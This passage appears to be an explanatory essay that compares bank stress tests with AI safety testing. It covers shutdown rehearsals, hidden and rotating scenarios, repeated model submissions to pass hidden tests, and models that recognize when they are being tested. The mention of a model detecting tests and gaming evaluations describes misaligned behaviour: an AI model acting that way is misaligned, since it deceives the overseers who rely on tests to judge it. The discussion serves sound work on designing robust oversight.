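Stopping a useful system is expensive, and false alarms make people reluctant to do it again. A company can lower that cost by rehearsing shutdowns, as offices hold fire drills, and by keeping an older version ready for customers. Unlike adding another scenario to the list, rehearsing a shutdown would help with several catastrophes at once, including some that nobody has described.

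### Hidden and rotating scenarios

A supervisor can also make the list harder to exploit. Suppose she has 20 scenarios and each year applies four, drawn at random after the banks have fixed their balance sheets. If a bank holds a position that does badly in only one of the 20, she has a 20% chance of discovering it in any year and a 67% chance over five years.

Whether this deters the bank depends on the penalty. If the position earns €10 million a year and discovery costs €40 million, the expected cost is €8 million a year, so the bank will keep the position. The bank would do better to sell only if discovery cost more than €50 million. If the bank knows all 20 scenarios, it can also look for a different position that does well in all of them, which no random draw would expose. Rotation saves the supervisor work, but only secrecy prevents a bank from preparing for all the scenarios. Secrecy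 also leads to the excessive caution that Leitner and Williams describe.

Results can also leak information about a hidden test, because an AI developer can keep submitting new versions of a model until one passes. The organization that runs the test can slow this by limiting attempts and reporting only a pass or a fail. It can do much less about a model that recognizes tests in general, since a hidden test may look as artificial as a published one. For such a model, copying the details of real work would matter more than keeping the questions secret.

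Secrecy and rotation make the test harder for banks to exploit, but they do not add events that the supervisor has not thought of. To find such events, she could commission a few scenarios each year from people who have never written one for her. Banks would find the test harder to predict, and the collection would come to include scenarios that her own staff might not have chosen. She could keep one or two familiar scenarios as a benchmark and publish the others after using them, so that outsiders could point out what was missing.
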